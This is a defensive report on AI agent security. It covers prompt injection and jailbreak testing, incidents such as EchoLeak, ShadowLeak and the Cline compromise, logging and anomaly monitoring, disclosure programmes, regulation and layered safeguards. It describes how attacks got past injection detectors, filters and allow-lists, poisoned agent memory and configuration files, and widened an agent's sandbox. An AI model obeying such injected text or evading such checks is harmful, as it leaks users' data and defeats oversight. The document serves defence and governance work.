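Providers also need a common way to describe the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, though less serious ones may exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a shared scale modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale rates jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and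 how easy they are to use. If providers adopted such a scale, outsiders could tell what a statement like Anthropic's rules out.

### What providers publish about prompt injection

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report prompt injection results so differently that readers can't use the figures to rank them. VentureBeat compared the companies' documents for their spring 2026 models. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan and AISI, an attack tool called Shade, and its own browser test with 129 environments. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services. Google divided its safety information on Gemini 3 between a model card and a separate report.

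Later results mostly compare a company's new model with its previous one. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it published, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The comparison helps a customer decide whether to upgrade from Opus 5, but not whether to choose Anthropic or Google.

Trajectory Labs' tests of Anthropic's auto mode come closer to a direct comparison. When no automated reviewer was in place, the firm's attacks succeeded far more often against GPT-5.6 Sol than against recent Claude models, even though the firm had developed the attacks on an older Claude model. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on the older one.

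Public contests give every model the same attackers. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest on indirect injection in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American testing institutes. Participants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing, which is demanding but realistic, since a user who sees something odd may stop the agent. Attackers succeeded against every model.

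Tests by security vendors can give much worse results than the model providers' own. In *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), the vendor Alice tested eight leading models as agents in 147 hostile office scenarios, and each model failed in most of them. But Opus 5 had resisted every attack in Anthropic's browser test. Each company benefits from the kind of result it reported, but the scenarios also differ, so both results could be right. A deployer can't assume that its own system will match either one.

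### What a deployer can do without a research team

A deployer has an advantage over outside researchers because it knows exactly what its system can do. It can list the system's tools and write down the worst use of each one and whose text could cause it. Ten scenarios based on real tools are likely to be more useful than a thousand general jailbreak prompts. For the email assistant, one scenario would be a stranger's message that makes it send an attachment outside the company, and another would be a shared document that makes it delete messages.

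The team then needs a safe copy of the system with test accounts and invented data. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* describes how the company builds such environments. They include tools for reading and sending email, along with realistic messages. Some messages contain a placeholder, which the software replaces with an attack when the agent reads the message, so the team can reuse one mailbox for many attacks. As in AgentDojo, ordinary software can check whether an attack worked.

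Testers should pair each attack with a similar but harmless request. For example, if they test a stranger's request for the March invoices, they should also test the same request from the company's accountant. A filter that blocks both does not distinguish the attack from the legitimate request.

These cases form a regression suite, a set of saved tests that a team repeats after every change to check that nothing has got worse. The team should run it whenever the model, system prompt, tools or filters change and, given Cisco's result for Grok, whenever the reasoning setting changes. The team should permanently add any attack that succeeds in testing or in real use.

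A model can respond differently to the same text, so the team should run each case several times and be cautious about drawing conclusions from small differences. If 4 of 200 attack runs succeeded before an update and 9 of 200 succeed after it, the increase could easily be chance. But if an attack scenario used to fail every time and now succeeds in most runs, the team should investigate it whatever the average success rate. To be reasonably confident that the success rate on similar attacks is below 1%, a team needs about 300 runs with no successes.

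MLCommons recommends keeping the test data, settings, logs and grader version for every run. Without these records, a team can't tell whether a better score came from a safer system or a more lenient grader.

A test suite that employees write contains only the attacks they thought of. Outside testers can find some that they missed, and a small company might hire them for a few days before launch and again when it adds a powerful tool. The company should give the testers the system prompt and a test account, since real attackers may obtain both. It should also ask how many hours they spent and what they tried, because a report that lists no successful attacks means little without this information.

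The team should set its release thresholds before it sees the results, because afterwards it may be tempted to excuse a failure. The thresholds below are examples for the email assistant.

| What the team measures | Example threshold | What to do if the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attachments sent to a new address without approval | None in any run | Stop the release and repair the software that enforces the rule |
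| Runs in which the model tries to obey an injection but software blocks it | No more than 2%, and no clear rise since the last version | Find the weak scenarios and consider keeping the old model |
| Harmless tasks completed | No more than 2 percentage points below the last version | Adjust the filter or prompt that blocks them |
| Serious attacks that outside testers found | None left unrepaired | Repair the weakness or remove the tool |

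The first threshold can be zero failures because ordinary software enforces the rule, so even one failure reveals a fault that engineers can find. Teams can't expect a model to enforce a rule without ever failing.

If a team keeps rewording the system prompt until every saved attack fails, it may have fixed only those attacks. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. A deployer can similarly set aside a fifth of its test cases, hide them from the people who write the prompt, and run them only before a release.

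## What should an organisation monitor, and what should it do after an attack?

Testing before release finds only the attacks that testers think of. Once a system is in use, an organisation needs records that reveal other attacks, and a plan for responding to those that succeed.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak a company's data to an outsider. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The victim didn't have to click anything. An ordinary question could trigger the leak if it led Copilot to retrieve the email. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's prompt, including the whole chat history and any company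 files it had fetched.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how a malicious email got past Copilot's safeguards. The injection detector failed to flag the email, the output filter missed the link that carried the data, and the list of approved websites included a Microsoft service that could relay requests elsewhere. Copilot had put the outside email and confidential files into the same prompt and relied on filters to prevent a leak. Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating outside email from internal documents could have stopped the attack.

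Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, either for this flaw or for a later one in the product, described in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had dealt with EchoLeak before it affected any customers, and there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it. Outsiders can't easily check this, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence because a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

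A customer's own logs may not show an attack on a hosted assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews ShadowLeak, a demonstration in which ChatGPT's Deep Research tool took private data from a connected Gmail account and sent it to the researchers. The attack worked every time in their repeated tests, and OpenAI fixed it in August 2025. Because the request left from OpenAI's servers, it might not have appeared in the logs of the user's browser or the company's computers. Before buying a hosted assistant, an organisation should therefore ask which activity records the provider will supply.

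### A real attack on Cline

Cline, which makes a coding assistant, suffered an attack in February 2026 and published an unusually detailed account. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company had set up an agent in December to sort problem reports posted on its public code repository. Anyone could post a report, and the agent could run commands, so a malicious report could give an attacker a route to the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

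Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported this to Cline on 1 January. Cline did not act until Khan published the finding on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one. The management page showed no active credentials, so staff thought they had finished.

Eight days later, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which remained available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, without users asking for it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data, but the attacker could have added something much more harmful. Khan tested the weakness only on a copy of the repository, according to a statement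 that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

Luck also limited the damage in an earlier case. In July 2025 an attacker used a stolen credential to insert instructions to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. Matsuoka reports that a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.

### What criminals are trying

Many of the best-known prompt injection cases are researchers' demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four from a period of about ten days in July 2026. In one, another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's email and calendar.

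Criminals are also experimenting with prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In October another firm, Barracuda, found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. Finding a planted instruction shows what the attacker wanted, but it doesn't show whether any agent followed it.

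Criminals also use jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

The 32% rise in malicious injections that McKerchar cites comes from a scan by Google. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages, for phrases typical of injections. They then used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted injections.

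Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or attempts to keep AI systems off a site. A small number were meant to steal data, and others to delete files, but these were crude. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Google gives the rise only as a percentage, which shows that attempts are increasing but not how common they are. The scan left out most social media and could miss injections with unusual wording. It also didn't cover email, which is how both EchoLeak and the phishing messages arrived.

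### What to log

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add the agent's use of its memory and any change to its identity or privileges. For an email assistant, the log might contain:

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
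| Full prompts and answers, with the model version | What the model had read when it acted |
| The source of each piece of outside text | Whether an instruction came from the owner, a colleague or a stranger |
| Tool calls, with the exact recipient and file | What left the mailbox |
| Refusals and blocked answers | Who is testing the safeguards |
| Failed and denied tool calls | Who may still be refining an attack |
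| Changes to memory, settings and permissions | Whether an attack could return in a later session |

The agencies advise checking an agent's reports against independent system logs. A manipulated agent might tell its owner that it filed a message when it had forwarded it.

Failed tool calls are worth monitoring because, as David C points out, an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Suppose a stranger's email makes the assistant try to forward the March invoices, and software blocks the call because the address is new. Two days later, another email makes the assistant try to copy them to a public folder it has no permission to use. No data has leaked and the owner has noticed nothing, but the two failures show that someone can already influence the model and is looking for a tool that will get the invoices out.

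Cline may have had a warning of this kind. Snyk's timeline of the incident lists suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release process between 31 January and 3 February, two weeks before the altered release. But a log with no failures doesn't prove that a system is safe, because an attacker who practises on another copy of the product leaves no trace in the victim's records.

Agent logs grow quickly because the software typically sends the model the whole prompt again at each step, with the latest result added. If each of 20 steps adds 2,000 tokens, saving every prompt in full stores 420,000 tokens, of which only 40,000 are new. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging. One way to do this is to save each piece of text once and record which prompts contained it.

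Full logs also gather private messages in one place, which makes them a target for theft. An organisation can remove passwords before it saves the text, limit who may read the logs, and record each time someone does. It also has to decide how long to keep the logs. Cline's weakness existed for 58 days before the altered release, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days couldn't have investigated the first four weeks. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text after a few months but keep a short record of each tool call for longer.

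The agencies also advise running agents without write access to the logs. The software that carries out tool calls should write them, so that a manipulated agent can't omit or erase entries.

### Telling an attack from a busy day

Nobody can read every entry, so the agencies recommend anomaly detection. Software checks an agent's behaviour against fixed rules or against what is normal for that agent, and raises an alert or pauses the agent when it finds a mismatch. For example, it might flag an assistant that usually opens five documents a day and suddenly opens 300.

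False alarms are a problem here too. A company with 2,000 assistants that each make 50 tool calls a day has 100,000 calls to check daily. If its software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff get 100 false alerts on a normal day and many more at the end of the quarter, when the finance team sends its invoices.

Combining signals can reduce the number of false alerts. The software might alert staff only if an unusual tool call also sends an attachment to a new address and follows a message from a stranger. If one in 20 false alerts meets those conditions, staff would have five to read instead of 100. The narrower rule would miss an attacker who sends data through a colleague's account, so the company could save the other 95 alerts and check whether any agent or sender appears in them repeatedly.

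The agencies also suggest automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This can stop a fast attack, but if one suspicious email shuts down the whole assistant, a stranger can disable it at will. Setting the email aside and blocking only the tool involved would cause less disruption.

### What a provider can see across accounts

A deployer sees only its own users, but a provider can notice when, say, 40 new accounts disguise the same forbidden request in the same unusual way. If a deployer sends all its customers' requests through one account, the provider can't tell one persistent attacker from many ordinary users. The deployer can solve this without revealing names by passing on a coded identifier for each customer.

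Rate limits also work less well if the organisation can't link accounts run by the same attacker. Suppose a jailbreak attempt succeeds once in 1,000 tries and each account may send 50 requests a day. An attacker would need about 20 days on average with one account, but only half a day with 40.

Most single flags are false, so a provider should look for a pattern, such as 40 disguised versions of one refused question, before it suspends anyone. Even a justified suspension achieves little if the person can open another account. When someone runs a downloadable model on their own computer, its maker has no account to suspend, and any monitoring is up to whoever operates the model.

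Measures against abuse can intrude on users. To detect abuse, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A customer whose agent received such a prompt would have had trouble telling it from an attack. The company announced in December 2026 that it would stop sending them.

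Providers can also check who their users are and give some of them fewer restrictions. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

This lets a security team do work that Fable's classifiers would block, without offering the same help to everyone. It may also make flags on Fable more informative, if many of the specialists who used to trigger them have moved to Mythos. But the protection now depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants and how well approved users guard their logins. A dishonest employee or a stolen password could give an attacker the less restricted model, so Anthropic still needs to monitor verified accounts.

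### Responding to an attack

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to write and test procedures for containing and recovering from an attack on an agent. If staff discover that the email assistant has sent invoices to a stranger, they should first switch off every tool that can send, change or delete anything. Before restarting the assistant, they should copy its current prompt, memory and settings, because a restart may erase evidence.

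The next step is to revoke every credential the agent could have read, even if it doesn't seem to have used them. Cline now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on the management page. It has also stopped using long-lived credentials to publish its command-line tool, so an attacker has less to steal.

Staff then need to find out what the model read and did. They can follow the log back from the forwarded invoices to the email that caused the forwarding, and search for the same text in other mailboxes. The search should go back to the day the weakness appeared. Cline examined every release since installing the agent, across four distribution channels, and found only the one unauthorised version. If the assistant runs on the provider's servers, staff will have to get some of this evidence from the provider.

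Deleting the hostile email isn't enough if the agent has saved part of it. Matsuoka cites a study in which assistants stored false memories from documents and web pages. When an assistant later retrieved one, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests.

Hostile instructions can also survive in an agent's settings, where clearing the chat would not remove them. In May 2026, malicious software in about 323 public code packages added commands to coding agents' configuration files, and those commands ran at the start of each session. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a jailbreak bundle for OpenAI's Codex that changes the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent advertises another company's service.

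After an attack, staff should check the agent's memory, document store, startup files and plugins, and restore clean copies from before the attack. This is much easier if each saved memory includes its source and date. Without them, the organisation may have to delete every memory the agent has saved since the first suspicious message.

The organisation should tell people whose data leaked what was exposed and what they can do about it. It should also warn anyone who received a message from the manipulated assistant, since they may have trusted it. Cline told users how to check their version and remove the unwanted program. The organisation should also tell the provider about the attack, because other customers may have the same weakness. Data protection law may also require it to inform a regulator, sometimes within days, so the plan should name the person who decides whether to do so.

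The repair should close the route that the attack used. Requiring approval for attachments to new addresses would stop both the original email and a reworded version, whereas blocking the email's exact wording would stop only the original. Cline removed its sorting agent and decided that any future one would have read-only access and be unable to run commands. Staff should add the attack and several variations to the regression suite, then restore the assistant's tools one at a time, starting with those that only read.

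### How researchers report weaknesses

Cline began a repair 39 days after Khan reported the problem to it, and within half an hour of the report's publication. Any organisation that runs an agent needs an address for such reports and someone who reads them. Cline is now setting up a formal process with deadlines.

Researchers who find a data leak like EchoLeak can often report it as an ordinary software flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks, say that jailbreaks are harder to report. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several providers. In August 2026 they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading providers with a concrete route for jailbreak reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that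 had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties, which pay researchers for jailbreaks that get a model to help with weapons of mass destruction. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them from discussing even a repaired jailbreak outside the programme without consent, and it is unclear whether they may warn another provider whose model has the same weakness. The companies also grade the severity of each report themselves, often by unpublished criteria. They have an incentive to give low grades, because they like to advertise that their safeguards have withstood outside testing.

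Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the flaw is fixed would let others use it to get harmful help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and propose that researchers keep their prompts and the harmful answers private but be free to describe the work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. This would make it harder for a provider to suppress a report.

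Google objects to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which don't let researchers explain their methods. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards supports their argument, although the repaired safeguards also blocked more harmless requests.

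After the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over that jailbreak, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Reporters are unpaid, but they can tell other affected providers and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. There is no equivalent channel for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains this difference more than the severity of the risk does.

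In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected provider at once and publish how long each took to fix the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though providers don't have to respond.

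## Which safeguards are recommended, who is responsible for them, and how do they combine?

Government agencies and standards bodies largely agree on which safeguards an organisation should use to protect an AI system. They disagree on how much risk the organisation may accept once those safeguards are in place, and most of their advice is not legally binding.

### What the official guidance recommends

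The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes partners published their guidance in May 2026 for organisations that build or use agents. The UK's NCSC, one of those partners, issued its own interim advice in August after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, covers all kinds of AI systems and assigns each duty to a particular role.

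OWASP publishes one list of risks for LLM applications and another for agents, in which it ranks hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges highest. NIST publishes a catalogue of attacks. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency also published ten practices for responding to incidents with "rogue" agents, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

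| Guidance | Filters | Limits outside the model | Role of people | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies (2026) | Use them as partial protection | Minimum permissions, isolation, constraints the agent can't override | Approve high-impact actions in advance | Test a response plan and keep a safe version to return to |
| NCSC (2025 and 2026) | Mark outside text, distrust lists of known bad phrases, consider classifiers at higher risk | Sandboxes, no network access by default, short-lived credentials | Named people oversee higher-risk agents | Be able to halt an agent at once |
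| ETSI (2025) | Check and clean inputs | Only the permissions the system needs to function | Build in the means of oversight | Plan for incidents and recovery |
| OWASP list for LLM applications (2025 edition) | Filter inputs and outputs | Least privilege | Approve high-risk actions | – |
| NIST (2025 and 2026) | Useful but incomplete | Assume that injection can succeed | – | Prepare, detect, respond, recover and report |

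A dash marks a subject that is not central to the document.

None of these bodies treats a filter as sufficient. The Five Eyes agencies recommend deny-lists and David C distrusts them, but they probably mean different things by the term. David C means lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can evade by rewording. The agencies list theirs among "hard constraints", which suggests lists of forbidden actions, such as deleting an audit log, that software can block however the attacker words the request.

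Lists of permitted actions, or allow-lists, have weaknesses too. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, described attacks that allow-lists had made easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list. Fogel also described cases in which the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. Such cases are one more reason not to let an agent change its own permissions. The NCSC also advises several layers of isolation and regular checks of their settings.

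The Five Eyes agencies emphasise having people approve important actions, while Fogel argues that manual review can fail when the attacker's instructions reach an agent, and wants monitoring and automatic containment that work at the agent's speed. An organisation can do both, for example by having a person approve each large payment and using software to stop an agent that is making 50 small ones a minute, which is too fast for a person to review.

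### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The Five Eyes agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is the strictest advice in any of these documents. Taken literally, it rules out many products already on sale.

The NCSC co-wrote that recommendation, but its August advice covers riskier uses. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes controls for agents that have access to live systems and make decisions with little human involvement. The NCSC asks organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept, and then to choose controls to match, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

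The Five Eyes document is less absolute than the recommendation sounds. It suggests that several agents and then a person approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for such actions. The agencies also advise caution only "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". They support this caution with hypothetical scenarios rather than figures on losses, so it rests on the judgement of experienced people and is hard to test.

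The advice is a sensible default, but a task's risk depends on the limits around it as well as on its subject. An agent that can refund up to $20 on a customer's own order poses little financial risk, whereas one with open access to the payment system poses a great deal. A spending limit doesn't, however, reduce the risk of exposing customers' addresses. An organisation that departs from the advice should record its reasons and the limits it relies on.

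### What the law requires

ETSI's standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements bind only organisations that have agreed to follow the standard, for example in a contract. The American incident practices are also voluntary.

Voluntary guidance can still affect what courts, regulators and customers regard as reasonable care. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises clients to anticipate rising compliance expectations and to keep records showing how they reduced their risks.

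Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It specifically includes inputs designed to make a model err, a description that fits prompt injection although the article doesn't name it.

Those requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

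Many systems will never fall under Article 15. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications, so the recruitment tool in David C's example would qualify. A shop's customer-support assistant generally would not, even if it handles money. Organisations that use a high-risk system will also have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

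Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against adversarial attack, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). None of this requires the maker to secure a product that another company builds on its model.

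According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent since 2 December 2026. Providers of image models therefore now have a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to prevent users from jailbreaking the models to produce such material.

Data protection law applies whether or not a system is high-risk. A company that lets a support assistant leak customers' addresses may have breached its duty to secure personal data, even though the AI Act's deadline is a year away.

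### Who supplies each layer

ETSI uses "Developer" for an organisation that creates or adapts a model or system, and "System Operator" for one that deploys it. One company can be both. The roles correspond roughly to provider and deployer, and how they divide the work depends on how the deployer obtains the model.

| Layer | Finished product | Model reached through an API | Self-hosted open-weight model |
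|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model provider | Model provider | Model's maker, but the deployer has to check it |
| Classifiers for dangerous content | Product supplier or its model provider | Provider for a few severe harms, deployer for the rest | Deployer |
| Monitoring accounts for misuse | Supplier, while the customer watches its own staff | Provider sees the deployer's account, deployer sees individual users | Deployer |
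| Marking and screening outside text | Supplier | Deployer | Deployer |
| Permissions and spending limits | Supplier builds them, customer sets them | Deployer | Deployer |
| Human approval | Supplier builds the request, customer chooses who approves | Deployer | Deployer |
| Logs of what the system did | Supplier, with access for the customer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Repairs after an attack | Supplier | Provider for the model, deployer for the application | Deployer |

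A customer who buys a finished product controls little except what the product can access. When researchers found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, only Microsoft could fix it. A customer could have reduced the possible damage by not giving Copilot access to its most confidential files.

When a deployer uses a model through an API, the deployer and the provider can easily each assume that the other has dealt with a problem. A deployer may think the provider's classifiers will stop a customer from manipulating a refund, although the provider built them to catch misuse involving weapons and cyberattacks and doesn't know the refund rules. ETSI tries to prevent this by requiring developers to tell operators about any security threat they can't resolve, so that operators can plan for it. Operators must then tell their users.

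An organisation that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines gets no filters or account monitoring from the model's maker, so nobody outside the organisation will notice repeated jailbreak attempts. The model's refusal training comes with the weights, but it may be weak, as FAR.AI found with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and fine-tuning can weaken it further. ETSI requires organisations to repeat safety evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and to justify in writing the use of a poorly documented one.

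Self-hosting also has a security advantage. The highest of the four levels of network restriction in the NCSC's advice is a locally hosted model with no external network access. An injected instruction can't make the model send a file to an attacker if the machine has no outside connection. Self-hosting therefore suits a law firm whose own staff summarise confidential documents offline. It suits a public chatbot much less well, because strangers can type anything and the operator has to build every content filter itself.

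A deployer that modifies a model takes on more responsibility. ETSI notes that an operator who changes a system can become a provider under the AI Act and acquire the provider's legal duties.

### Contracts, owners and training

A contract can't stop an injection, but it can secure information and help that a deployer would otherwise lack. ETSI lists much of what a deployer should ask for:

- the results of the provider's security tests
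- notice of security updates, and a chance to try a new model version before it replaces the old one
- an explanation of where the provider stores data and whether it uses the data for training
- help with containing an incident

A deployer could also seek access to logs and a deadline for reporting incidents. The right to stay on an old model version for some months is worth having too, because an organisation can't go back to a version the provider has withdrawn. A small customer may have to accept a large provider's standard terms. If those terms exclude something important, the customer can only choose another supplier or give the system less access.

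Someone within the organisation must be responsible for the risk. In May the NCSC advised organisations to decide who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it before it touches real data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In the full text, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC adds that these people need both the power and an incentive to intervene. A manager whose bonus depends on how many queries the assistant handles, for example, has a reason to leave it running.

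David C wants risk owners to be aware of the residual risk from prompt injection. An owner who believes a filter has solved the problem may approve access they would otherwise refuse.

ETSI requires security training that fits each person's role. A developer needs to know how untrusted text enters a prompt, and David C warns that not every course on building AI systems covers this. Someone who approves refunds needs practice with false claims, including ones the assistant has summarised persuasively. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, likewise recommends scenarios that staff might meet in their jobs.

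### Starting small, or not starting

Before choosing safeguards, an organisation should ask whether it needs a model at all. The Five Eyes agencies suggest considering whether to simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent. If hundreds of customers email a company to ask where their parcels are, a tracking link may remove the need for an assistant to read their emails.

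Even where a model is useful, a smaller role may be enough. ETSI tells developers to manage the risk from functions a system doesn't need, such as a model's ability to read images in a service that handles only text. Each unused function gives an attacker another way in. The NCSC says an agent is not ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

Organisations that go ahead should increase an agent's access and autonomy in steps. The NCSC distinguishes systems whose actions people approve beforehand, systems that people watch and can interrupt, and systems that run without review. An agent can move through these stages as evidence builds up. The NCSC also suggests running early trials during office hours, when more people are available to notice a problem, and allowing night and weekend work only after the controls have proved effective.

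A staged rollout limits the damage from design mistakes, but it gives weaker evidence of how well the system resists attacks. Few people will attack a pilot with 50 users, so a month without a successful attack may show only that nobody tried. The team still needs to run its own attacks on the system before each expansion.

ETSI recommends being able to restore a known good state, and the Five Eyes agencies advise keeping earlier versions and using continuous evaluation to decide when to reduce an agent's autonomy. A team that sets the conditions for reducing autonomy in advance won't have to argue about them during an incident.

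### How much protection several layers give

Suppose an organisation has three layers that each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the same 10% of attacks beat all three layers, the second and third add nothing and 10% get through. That is a hundred times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers failed independently, even though each layer blocks 90% of attacks when tested alone in both cases.

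The general formula is

P(all three fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A failed) × P(C fails | A and B failed).

The vertical bar means "given that". A supplier's test usually measures how often layer B fails against all attacks, but the buyer needs to know how often it fails against attacks that have already got past layer A. That rate may be much higher.

Even a small weakness shared by all the layers can account for most of the attacks that get through. Suppose each of the three layers stops 90% of attacks overall, but 1% of attacks beat all three for a common reason, such as using a language that none of them handles well. If the layers fail independently on the remaining attacks, about 1.1% of all attacks get through, roughly 11 times the 0.1% expected under full independence. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, because that 1% would get past it too.

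In Anthropic's study of approvals in Claude Code, the automated reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands. Human testers refused only 6 of them. Based on their overall refusal rate, they would have refused about 16 if the two checks had failed independently. Dangerous commands that the automated reviewer classified as harmless probably looked harmless to people too.

Two prompt injection filters are likely to share weaknesses because both check the same text, and their makers may have trained them on the same public collections of attacks. An email written like routine office correspondence could get past both.

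A permission limit applies whatever a message says. A $50 cap on refunds fails if an engineer types $500 by mistake or leaves another route to the payment system open, but a customer's message doesn't make either mistake more likely. A filter and a cap therefore fail more independently than two filters do.

They are not fully independent, though. If one administrator can change both, an attacker who steals that administrator's password can defeat both. An attacker who knows the cap can also ask for $49. The cap does not stop that attack at all, but it makes it cheap, so the benefit of a limit is easier to see in money than in attacks stopped:

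expected loss = attempts × share that succeed × average loss from each success

The table applies this to an invented case with 1,000 attempts a month, a filter that misses 10% of them, and an average loss of $400 when nothing limits the refund. The second filter resembles the first and catches only half of what the first misses.

| Safeguards | Successful attacks | Loss from each | Monthly loss |
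|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 100 | $400 | $40,000 |
| Two similar filters | 50 | $400 | $20,000 |
| One filter and a $50 cap | 100 | up to $50 | up to $5,000 |
| Two filters and a $50 cap | 50 | up to $50 | up to $2,500 |

Once the cap is in place, the second filter saves at most $2,500 a month, and it also blocks some harmless requests. If three filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block almost 3% of them (1 − 0.99³). The cap inconveniences only customers owed more than $50, and they can still get their money from a member of staff.

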